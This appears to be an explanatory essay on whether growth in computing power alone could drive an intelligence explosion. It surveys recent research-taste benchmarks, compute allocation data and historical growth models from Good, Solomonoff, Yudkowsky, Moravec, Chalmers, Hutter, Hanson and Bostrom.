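# Can More Computing Power Alone Cause an Intelligence Explosion, or Must Some Agent Direct the Research?

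## What "compute alone" means and what directing research involves

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), far faster than earlier progress. The statistician I. J. Good described one in 1965, in which a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Since then, computing power, or compute, has grown enormously, and AI systems have begun to do part of the research that produces new AI systems. Some arguments for an explosion rely mainly on the growth in compute and others on the systems' growing ability, and the two are easy to confuse. The question is whether more compute could cause an explosion by itself, or whether a directing agent, which could be a person, an AI system or some other process, must also choose what to research and judge the results.

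### One turn of the research cycle

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models plan experiments, splits a research project between two agents. A Researcher decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A Coder, always the same AI model, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The Researcher never touches the experiment code, and the Coder has instructions to make no research decisions.

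Their example task concerns the training data of a small language model. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them. A fixed script then trains the model, and the score is its prediction error on cleaner text, with every language counting equally. The pool is very uneven, with 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu. One turn of the cycle goes like this:

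1. Choose a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn did this themselves when they wrote the task.
2. Design an experiment. The Researcher starts with a plain baseline: no filtering, an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens for each language, and the Zulu and Basque text repeated until it fills its share.
3. Run it. The Coder assembles the text, trains the model and scores it.
4. Judge the result. The Coder's report gives nine separate error figures. If Zulu does badly, the cause might be junk pages, or it might be that the model saw the same pages between four and five times.
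5. Decide what to try next, such as filtering the Zulu text or repeating it less.

Only the third step uses the H100. Each project has a budget of 40 hours of active chip time, and the Researcher's own thinking does not count towards it. But an AI Researcher also runs on chips, so the other four steps, which direct the use of compute, also consume compute when an AI performs them.

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They measure the last two parts as a multiplier on compute. If an expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's taste, and the gain equals that from doubling the compute available for experiments. This suggests that no experiment runs on compute without some direction. Even choosing experiments at random has a multiplier, though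 a low one, and the question is how far extra chips can make up for it. However, the test allows only one experiment at a time, so doubling the compute means doubling the time on the same chip. A bigger cluster allows more experiments per round, but no more rounds of learning from the last result.

A second experiment gives a rough measure of the value of choosing well. An AI agent can propose far more experiments than it can run, so in *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent draft 15 candidate solutions at each step and let a language model pick the one to execute. The agent then needed about 15 hours to match what it had otherwise achieved in 24. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the agent scored 0.684 without a chooser and 0.729 with the better of two choosers. An idealised chooser that ran all 15 candidates, with the extra runs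 not counted, and kept the best scored only 0.748. Better selection therefore has limited room to improve the score, and progress beyond that point depends on better candidates.

### Who or what could direct

People still seem to direct the research at the leading companies. *rTaste* (2026), a study of research judgement in AI agents, cites a risk assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, which looked at agents inside four frontier labs and found no evidence that any lab relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that AI at the company can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

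A single AI can do most of the cycle once somebody has set the problem, as the Researcher in TasteVal does. Many AIs can also share the work. In one Anthropic project, agents working in parallel on an open problem in AI safety proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Such a group may also be less varied than its size suggests. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a prompt with a question about whether the agent has any distinct research taste or just follows the leaderboard and the other agents, followed by an instruction to adopt a leading scientist's guiding heuristic and keep to it through failed experiments.

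The candidate that involves the least direction is a search procedure with a fixed score. The standard example is *autoresearch*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its loop, in which an agent edits a training script, trains for about five minutes, and keeps the edit if a single number improved or rolls it back if it did not. Nobody has to interpret the results, because the score determines whether each edit is kept. But a person chose the score, and a language model draws on knowledge it has absorbed to propose the edits, so both supply some direction. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that judgements of research direction cannot be derived from the metric that the loop optimises, and that such loops tend to settle into small refinements of the current best version. Consistent with this, Ji and Ding (2026) found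 in *Rehearse* that, in public logs from one family of loops, 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onwards. That is weaker evidence than it looks, since any researcher who takes the easy improvements first would show some decline.

### Three kinds of compute, three meanings of "alone"

AI developers use compute in three ways that matter here. They use training compute to produce the model they deploy, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run existing models, including models that do research.

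Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, over roughly the following year, are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to things like trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and count dollars rather than operations. Still, most of the money appears to go to work where somebody has to decide what is worth running.

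Each kind of compute suggests its own version of the claim that compute alone is enough.

In one version of "compute alone", humans still do all the research but have more chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With more chips, researchers can test more ideas and run larger tests. But the number and skill of the people choosing the tests don't change, so an intelligence explosion of this kind would require chips to substitute for human judgement on a large scale.

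"Compute alone" can mean running more copies of an AI whose skill does not change. Companies are already moving compute in this direction. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. It is a separate question whether many equally skilled researchers can do what one better researcher does. In *rTaste*, a team of agents did not on average propose measurably better experiments than a single agent built on the same model. That result covers small, inexpensive tests suggested by a recent paper, and extra copies could still help carry out experiments.

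*More training.* Developers apply more compute to training methods they already know, and the result is an AI that can direct research. "Alone" is most misleading in this version, because an agent still directs the research, although producing that agent takes only more compute and no new idea. Anthropic says models might lack research taste for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes. It also says that scaling up compute and data might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would wait for something like a new architecture. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the capabilities it can measure has levelled off so far, but it calls it unclear whether today's methods can produce that judgement.

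All three differ from the reverse case, in which AI directs the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether, once AI systems can fully automate AI research, better software could make progress faster and faster with no new hardware, an outcome called a software explosion. Forethought (2025) treats this as a separate type of intelligence explosion from the hardware loop, in which AI designs better chips. A software explosion, if it can happen, would show that growth in compute is not necessary for an intelligence explosion, but it would not show whether such growth is sufficient.

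### Effective compute and the growth law

To compare these cases, researchers usually track the growth of algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give one simple measure of A, based on the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text. By that measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

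Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by A, so a tenfold better algorithm on the old chips counts the same as the old algorithm on ten times the chips. If training compute grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with the chip stock, and A grows threefold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. That is very fast, but the growth rate stays constant as long as both of those rates hold.

Effective compute is also narrower than intelligence. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that even with unlimited effective compute, current AI designs might not succeed at tasks that lack a clear way to rate the output. Choosing a research problem seems to be one of those tasks.

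The simplest model of self-improvement makes the speed of progress depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which A rises. The constant k represents inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers and purchased chips. The exponent p measures the strength of the feedback. A 1% increase in A raises the speed of progress by about p%. When p = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. Each case in the table starts at A = 1 and uses k = 1, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

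| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

Every column here contains a feedback loop, but only the one with p = 1.5 explodes. The proportional growth rate is kA^(p−1). For p = 0.5, this rate falls as A rises, and growth is quadratic. For p = 1, the rate is constant, and growth is exponential. For p = 1.5, the rate rises without limit, and A reaches infinity at time 2, which is called singular growth. The columns are hard to tell apart early on, so p is hard to estimate from a few years of noisy data.

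A feedback loop by itself does not imply an explosion. Engineers have long used existing computers to design new ones, and Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement in a similar way. They consider acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs stay fixed, which in this model means p is above 1. Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee such acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

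Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, but growth can also be faster than exponential without being singular. In Forethought's example, dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate rises forever while A stays finite at every date. Forethought also argues that real improvement comes in rounds, each of which takes time. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so singular growth is impossible however large the gain per round.

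The versions of "compute alone" affect the growth law differently. Buying chips for human researchers raises k but does little to p, except that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. The feedback is stronger with copies of a fixed-skill AI, because the amount of AI labour is compute multiplied by A, so better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Progress could then accelerate without any copy getting smarter, which is why Forethought calls the outcome a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. If more training also makes the AI better at choosing experiments, each gain in A would improve the direction of the research as well as increase the amount of it, and p would be higher still.

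## 1965 to 1999: machine designers and ever faster hardware

### Good's argument is about design skill

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) based the case for an intelligence explosion on an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines.

This argument depends on there being a designer, not on how many computers exist or how quickly they get faster. It would still work if hardware stopped improving, as long as there were better designs left to find. A huge stock of fast machines that couldn't design anything would not start an intelligence explosion.

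Good thought hard about hardware, and guessed that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. But he treated hardware as a requirement for the first ultraintelligent machine. People would have to direct the research, by "speculation, theory, and experiment", needed to get the network's parameters and even the general approach to its design right. After that, ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

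One of Good's remarks comes closer to the idea that compute is enough. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that nobody needs a machine that is only as intelligent as a person, because having children is an easier way to get a human brain. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent, but he gave no argument for this. If the extra money only buys more of the same hardware, his claim implies that twice the hardware would probably yield far more than one human mind. Elsewhere in the paper, Good says that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people are more imaginative, but adds that a chess master does by routine much of what takes imagination in an amateur.

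The argument also leaves open how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to design. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument as a chain in which each machine can design a more intelligent one. Such a chain could run through intelligence levels of 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, improving forever without reaching 2.

### Solomonoff puts the researchers on the chips

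In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) observed that the work of computer scientists was doubling the computing power a dollar buys about every four years. He reasoned that if an equal number of equally capable machines joined them, the doubling time would fall to two years.

Two equations turn this into a loop:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers, so in the first equation the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community. With A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, a community of constant size 1 doubles x every four years.

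Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²c/dt² = Ac(dc/dt), which integrates to

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² term makes this growth singular, as in the growth law dA/dt = kA^p when p is above 1. With R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff finds that c reaches infinity after 4.62 years if R = 1, 11.11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.51 years if R = 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the time to infinity less than five times as long. (Integrating the equation directly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.)

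Solomonoff also estimated costs and dates. Hardware equal to one human brain might have cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of ordinary progress would reduce that to 100 million, and spending ten million dollars a year from then on would correspond to R = 0.1. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, but thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years.

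### The sum of the halving times

In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) posted a much shorter version to a mailing list, in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He wrote that computer power doubles every two years, and then that it doubles every two "subjective" years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Once the researchers are AIs running on the chips they improve, each doubling of speed lets them do the next two years' work in half the time. In *Staring Into The Singularity*, an essay Yudkowsky announced two days later, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on.

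Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doublings after the first take half the total time S. The first takes 2 years, so S = 2 + S/2, and S = 4 years. The first n doublings take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. Ten doublings make the chips 1,024 times as fast and take 3.996 years. If the researchers moved to faster chips continuously instead of once per doubling, speed s would follow ds/dt = (ln 2/2)s² and become infinite after about 2.9 years instead of 4.

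The economist Robin Hanson had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that recursive Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power, applied to the researchers themselves) outpaces any task, no matter how fast its difficulty grows. But making faster chips is itself a task, and his calculation assumes that it never gets harder.

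If each doubling instead needs k times as much research as the one before, then doubling n, counting from n = 0, takes 2kⁿ subjective years. The researchers are by then running at 2ⁿ times their original speed, so the doubling takes 2(k/2)ⁿ calendar years.

| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | First five doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
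| k = 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| k = 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84, 0.63 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| k = 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | never |
| k = 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75, 10.1 | 227 years | never |

For any k below 2, the total is 4/(2 − k) years. At k = 2, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential. At k = 3, the case Hanson described, the researchers keep getting faster, but the difficulty grows faster than their speed. In the growth law, p = 2 − log₂k, so the boundary k = 2 corresponds to p = 1.

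In a reply in the same thread, William Kitchen (1996) pointed out that computers were helping to design computers long before any AI researcher existed, through circuit simulators, automatic layout tools and compilers, and that the number of designers had also grown considerably. A growing and better equipped workforce had therefore produced the two-year doubling, which suggests that k was already above 1. If the workforce's combined output rose by half from one doubling to the next, k was 1.5, and Yudkowsky's four years become eight. If its output doubled each time, k was 2, and AI researchers would only keep up the old pace. Kitchen expected roughly this outcome, with a constant doubling time that might be shorter than before. He had no measurements, though, and the forecast depends on where k lies between 1 and 2.

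Without AI researchers, the explosion disappears from these models. If people design the chips at a constant speed and k = 1, chip speed doubles every two years indefinitely. After four years, the point at which Yudkowsky's sum reached infinity, the chips are only four times as fast. If k is above 1, a fixed human workforce can't sustain even exponential growth. In Solomonoff's equations, removing the AI researchers means holding c at 1 in the second equation, so that the new machines do no research. Computing power per dollar then rises about sevenfold in the 11.11 years that previously led to infinity, and more spending doesn't speed it up. So compute alone doesn't cause an explosion in these models. It matters because it runs the AI researchers, who are assumed to be competent from the start.

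### How fast the machines must improve

The sum can stay finite even if speed grows by less than a factor of two each generation, and the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much less is enough. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Vernor Vinge is the science fiction writer who popularised the term), Moravec (1999) uses two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V. When computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V.

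Moravec first supposed that each unit of knowledge (W) multiplies speed (V) by a constant factor, so that V = exp(W). This gives a singularity, but Moravec thought it "surely too optimistic". The assumption treats every advance as independent, so that the speedups from a better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a denser type of circuit all multiply together. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computation. Moravec therefore tried weaker relationships between knowledge and speed. V = W² still gives a singularity, but V = W gives only exponential growth, even though computers are doing all the research.

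To see why, suppose each unit of knowledge stands for one generation of machines, and each generation requires the same amount of thinking. Let the first generation take two years. If speed rises in proportion to the generation number, the generations take 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 years and so on. Each is shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit. If speed rises with the square of the generation number, they take 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 years and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years.

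Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solves dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) and gets x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ, which is infinite at t = n. An exponent of 1.1 gives a singularity at t = 10, and one of 1.01 gives a singularity at t = 100. Lowering the exponent postpones the singularity but doesn't remove it until the exponent reaches 1, where the growth rate is directly proportional to x. Moravec then tries growth rates that increase only slightly faster than x. If x grows at the rate x(1 + log x), it stays finite at every date, but if it grows at the rate x(1 + log x)², it becomes infinite at a finite date.

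This makes the infinity look very easy to get but also less important. The non-singular case x(1 + log x) has the solution exp(exp(t) − 1), which passes 10⁶⁴ at t = 5, when an ordinary exponential has reached 148. Once growth is that fast, no physical computer could follow either this curve or a singular one for long. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) argues that an infinity in a growth model probably marks the point where factors outside the model take over, and that the model may still describe the growth before it. Whether the growth rate rises at all therefore matters more, and that requires an exponent above 1 or at least a logarithmic factor like Moravec's. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, the inventor Ray Kurzweil found an exponent above 1 hard to justify on theoretical grounds, though a logarithmic factor seemed defensible.

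### Assumptions about researchers, speed and factories

Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's timelines start when machines can do research as well as people. Solomonoff wrote that the "most critical bottleneck" before then was a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years to arrive, and that too few people were working on it. Earlier attempts at self-improvement were also not encouraging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which did well on several other problems, had not found good rules of thumb for its own use.

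In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec found that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to AI researchers, and predicted that cheap hardware would match the brain in the 2020s. This links compute to capability, but human researchers were involved throughout, so we can't tell from the trend whether faster hardware would have produced machine researchers without them. Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Yudkowsky also gave up the argument from hardware, and later wrote that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

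The models also rest on the assumption that research speeds up in proportion to thinking. Hanson (1996) objected in the mailing-list thread that "Computer power does not equal smartness", a distinction that Hutter (2012) later developed in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. Kitchen replied that it doesn't need to equal smartness, because once machines have human-level intelligence, more speed is enough. That seems right only for research that consists mostly of thinking. Another objection, in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, is that progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years even though the "processors" involved, human brains, got no faster. This shows that research can accelerate for other reasons, but faster processors might still help.

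Solomonoff worried that proportionality was too pessimistic. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human colleagues have to put them into words. Current evidence suggests that simply adding more AI labour brings less than proportional gains. *Does AI speed up research?* (2026) estimates that, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional labour, but that running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. This counts against Solomonoff's equations, where c adds up machines as if each brought a full share of new research, but it doesn't refute his afterthought, which concerns one larger mind.

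Finally, factories and experiments have to keep up with the designers. Solomonoff wrote that the artificial computer scientists would help to speed up the construction of new machines, but his equations include no construction time. He admitted that costs had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that belief in undiscovered ones was "a faith based on performance of the past". In the 1996 thread, Eugene Leitl (1996) argued that hardware progress comes in jumps and would soon hit the limits of photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. He thought saturation had already begun, but this was premature, since Hutter still described Moore's law as valid sixteen years later. That record came from human designers working at human speed, however, so it is no evidence that a factory could deliver a new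 generation of chips in six months, then three, then six weeks. Any fixed delay per generation would make Yudkowsky's sum infinite.

One comment in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* went further and claimed that "a simple resistive term", such as glitches and power failures, can remove any singularity. In the continuous version of Yudkowsky's model, the feedback grows with the square of speed, so a drag proportional to speed would not always be enough. It would stop growth if it were strong enough at the start. Otherwise it would slow the early stages, but the machines would still reach infinite speed in finite time. To remove the singularity at every starting speed, the drag would have to grow at least as fast as the feedback.

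## 2001 to 2024: speed separated from intelligence

The models of the 1980s and 1990s mostly treated doubling a researcher's speed as equivalent to doubling the researcher's ability. Later writers distinguished speed from ability. Faster chips make any program run faster, but they make it more intelligent only if it can use the extra computation to make better decisions.

### Chalmers's premises

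Chalmers's 2010 argument has three premises. Each assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be AI as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children, which Bowden recommended as the easier way to get a human brain, isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust the process to produce intelligence far beyond a human's. Copying one person's brain into software might not be extendible either. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

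If more training with known methods is enough, compute alone could make premise 2 true, but the argument doesn't settle whether it is.

Premise 3 requires a designer and relies on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 25 generations multiply intelligence more than tenfold. But if the gains shrink fast enough with each generation, intelligence levels off, like the chain that never reaches 2.

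Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion, as in Yudkowsky's sum of halving times, from an intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other, but they combine well. In his example, each machine needs two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, so infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years. Without the speedup, the first tenfold gain in intelligence takes about 50 years. Machines that gain only speed become arbitrarily fast within four years but never get smarter.

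### What extra compute does to a mind

Hutter agreed with most of this and asked what exactly would explode. He imagined a virtual world of software minds, perhaps scans of human brains, and considered different ways that world could use a growing supply of compute.

Suppose the extra compute makes the minds and their surroundings run twice as fast. The inhabitants make the same decisions as before, because their conversations and experiments speed up along with their thoughts. They notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which appears to slow down. Even reaching infinite speed in a finite time would only fit an endless, otherwise ordinary history into a few years of outside time. People outside might see a century of research finished in a day, which would matter enormously to them, but no individual mind would have become more intelligent.

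Speeding up only the minds is closer to the real situation of AI researchers. Each mind can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also receives less new information per hour of thought, and Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. An AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for the same training runs. If only the surroundings speed up, each decision is better informed but gets less thought.

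The extra compute could also run more minds of the same size. Hutter argues that each mind's intelligence would then stay bounded, even with better algorithms, because its compute is bounded. A larger society may still produce more inventions per year. It might also count as a more intelligent whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and its quality.

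The remaining option is to give each mind more compute, which helps only if the mind's decision algorithm uses it well. Many AI algorithms give better answers the longer they run. In simple search and planning problems, some would reach the best possible answer with unlimited compute, but in realistic learning problems they tend to level off below it. The exception in Hutter's paper is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would decide optimally in any situation given infinite compute, but no real computer can run it. Someone or something therefore has to find an algorithm that uses the chips well in practical systems.

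In Hutter's own scenario, competition directs the research without any agent planning it. Minds that are better at getting and using compute spread, and the others die out. As the compute per mind grows, this selection raises individual intelligence.

Whether intelligence explodes can also depend on how we measure it. Hutter prefers a measure that runs from 0 to 1, based on expected performance across all environments. If a chess program's score I rises steadily to 1, which means perfect play, the score doesn't explode, but the same progress measured as 1/(1 − I) reaches infinity in finite time.

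Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of compute implausible, "even with algorithmic improvements". He gives little argument for this, and a limit set by hardware matters only if today's software is close to it. Chess suggests that software can be far from that limit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares IBM's Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. A gap of about 500 rating points means that the newer program should take about 95% of the points in a match, using about a fifth of the compute. But people wrote the better program, so this is evidence that software has room to improve, not that it can improve itself.

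### A tool or an agent

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI self-improvement in blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and a working hypertext system, and planned to use computer tools to build better ones. The team was decades ahead, but its tools didn't make it radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team fell short because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the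 small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought an AI rewriting its own thinking would differ from Engelbart's tools, which helped people whose brains stayed the same. The AI would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. He compared this to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, which turns linear growth into exponential growth. Human science already reinvests knowledge and has grown roughly exponentially or a little faster, so he expected that an AI reinvesting in its own thinking would either run out of improvements almost at once or improve explosively.

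Yudkowsky had examples of self-improvement that stalled. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster only once, perhaps by 50%. Lenat's Eurisko improved some of its own rules and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought that anything between stalling and taking off would require an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. This seems too strong, because in the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, any p between 0 and 1 avoids both outcomes. Over a few years, the result could look like steady progress.

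In *What I Think, If Not Why*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving AI would get "near the limits of their current hardware". Hutter later found roughly this idea implausible. A reader objected that an AI that can improve itself won't necessarily start a cascade, just as a compiler can improve itself without starting one.

In Yudkowsky's account, more compute alone could start an intelligence explosion, but only in an AI that already directs its own improvement. He wrote that he wouldn't fear Cyc, a large hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. But he also imagined an AI on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. If it got ten thousand times the compute, and its mediocre algorithm made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, those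 plans would take five years. Every later improvement would also apply to ten thousand times as much hardware, so it would be more likely to lead to further ones.

By 2013, Yudkowsky had roughly ranked the ways to use a given amount of compute. Running more minds helps least, running larger or faster ones helps more, and running better-designed ones helps most. He argued informally that no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output, and that Intel hadn't hired twice as many researchers to get new chips twice as fast, presumably because later discoveries depend on earlier ones. He also thought self-improvement could start well below the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence after perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI that searched much more cleverly might produce human-level intelligence without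 being as good as a human computer scientist.

Hanson repeatedly emphasized the number of contributors. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many little things and occasional bigger ones. He also regards firms as already a kind of superintelligence, and *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) discusses why they nevertheless improve only slowly. In a passage quoted in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he adds that the AI would have to be a full agent with its own plans and be extremely good at managing its internal coordination.

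Yudkowsky's best reply is that firms and economies can't reinvest their gains in better brains. Every advance from farming to computers came from roughly the same human brain, so the slow growth of firms is weak evidence about a system that can improve its own intelligence. He also argued that an AI wouldn't necessarily share its improvements. Hominid brains pulled far ahead of chimpanzee brains because hominid genes didn't spread to chimpanzees, while countries that fall behind can import technology. He partly conceded the point about sharing, because chess programs had improved faster once developers began to share code.

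Hanson also expected growth to accelerate. He predicted an economy of copied human minds running on computers, and in 2008 he put the doubling time of the next growth era at between a week and a month. Compute would turn directly into skilled labour, though no copy would be smarter than the person it came from. Both men assumed that capable agents would direct the research, but they disagreed about whether one AI could cause the acceleration alone or whether it would take a whole economy.

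### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a common form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence. O is "optimization power", the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. R is "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

Compute affects both O and R. More chips can run more or faster AI researchers, which raises O. They can also improve the system directly, so R is lower when hardware is easy to add. O also depends on how well the research is directed, because effort is "weighted by its quality", so a huge cluster running badly chosen experiments supplies a lot of compute but very little optimization power.

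Bostrom's main numerical example starts from a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months while people put a constant effort into improving it. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, each extra unit must get easier, so R has to fall as 1/I. Now let the AI add effort of its own in proportion to I, and suppose that at the start this equals the human effort. Then

dI/dt = bI(1 + I), with b = (ln 2)/18 per month.

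The 1 stands for the outside researchers and the second I for the AI's own work. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, matching the figures for Bostrom's model in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

The next table changes the assumption about R and removes the AI from the research. Every case starts with I = 1 and the same recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as I rises | Time for a thousandfold gain if the AI contributes | Time if only outside researchers contribute |
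|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 18 months | 15 years |
| Stays constant | 13 years | 2,200 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 2,100 years | 1.1 million years |

The longer times shouldn't be taken literally, but comparing them is still informative. Moving down one row slows progress about as much as taking the AI out of the research. Only the top left case becomes infinite, which requires both an AI that contributes to its own design and improvements that keep getting easier.

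### Benthall on data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. If O and R are both linear in I, then

dI/dt = (α₁I + β₁)/(α₂I + β₂),

and for large I the right side approaches the constant α₁/α₂. Growth becomes linear, as in the bottom left case of the table. Benthall says that Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility. That is not quite fair, since Thorstad notes that Bostrom expected improvements to brain emulations to hit diminishing returns fairly soon.

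Benthall's more original argument concerns prediction, which he regards as a necessary part of intelligence. An ideal predictor starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis H and updates it on data D by Bayes's rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D)

The predictor could do this calculation more accurately, but only until the result is exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition the set of probabilities it starts with before it has any data. Better data would help without any known limit, but the data has to come from outside the predictor. Benthall concludes that an AI can't improve very far by rewriting its own code and would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

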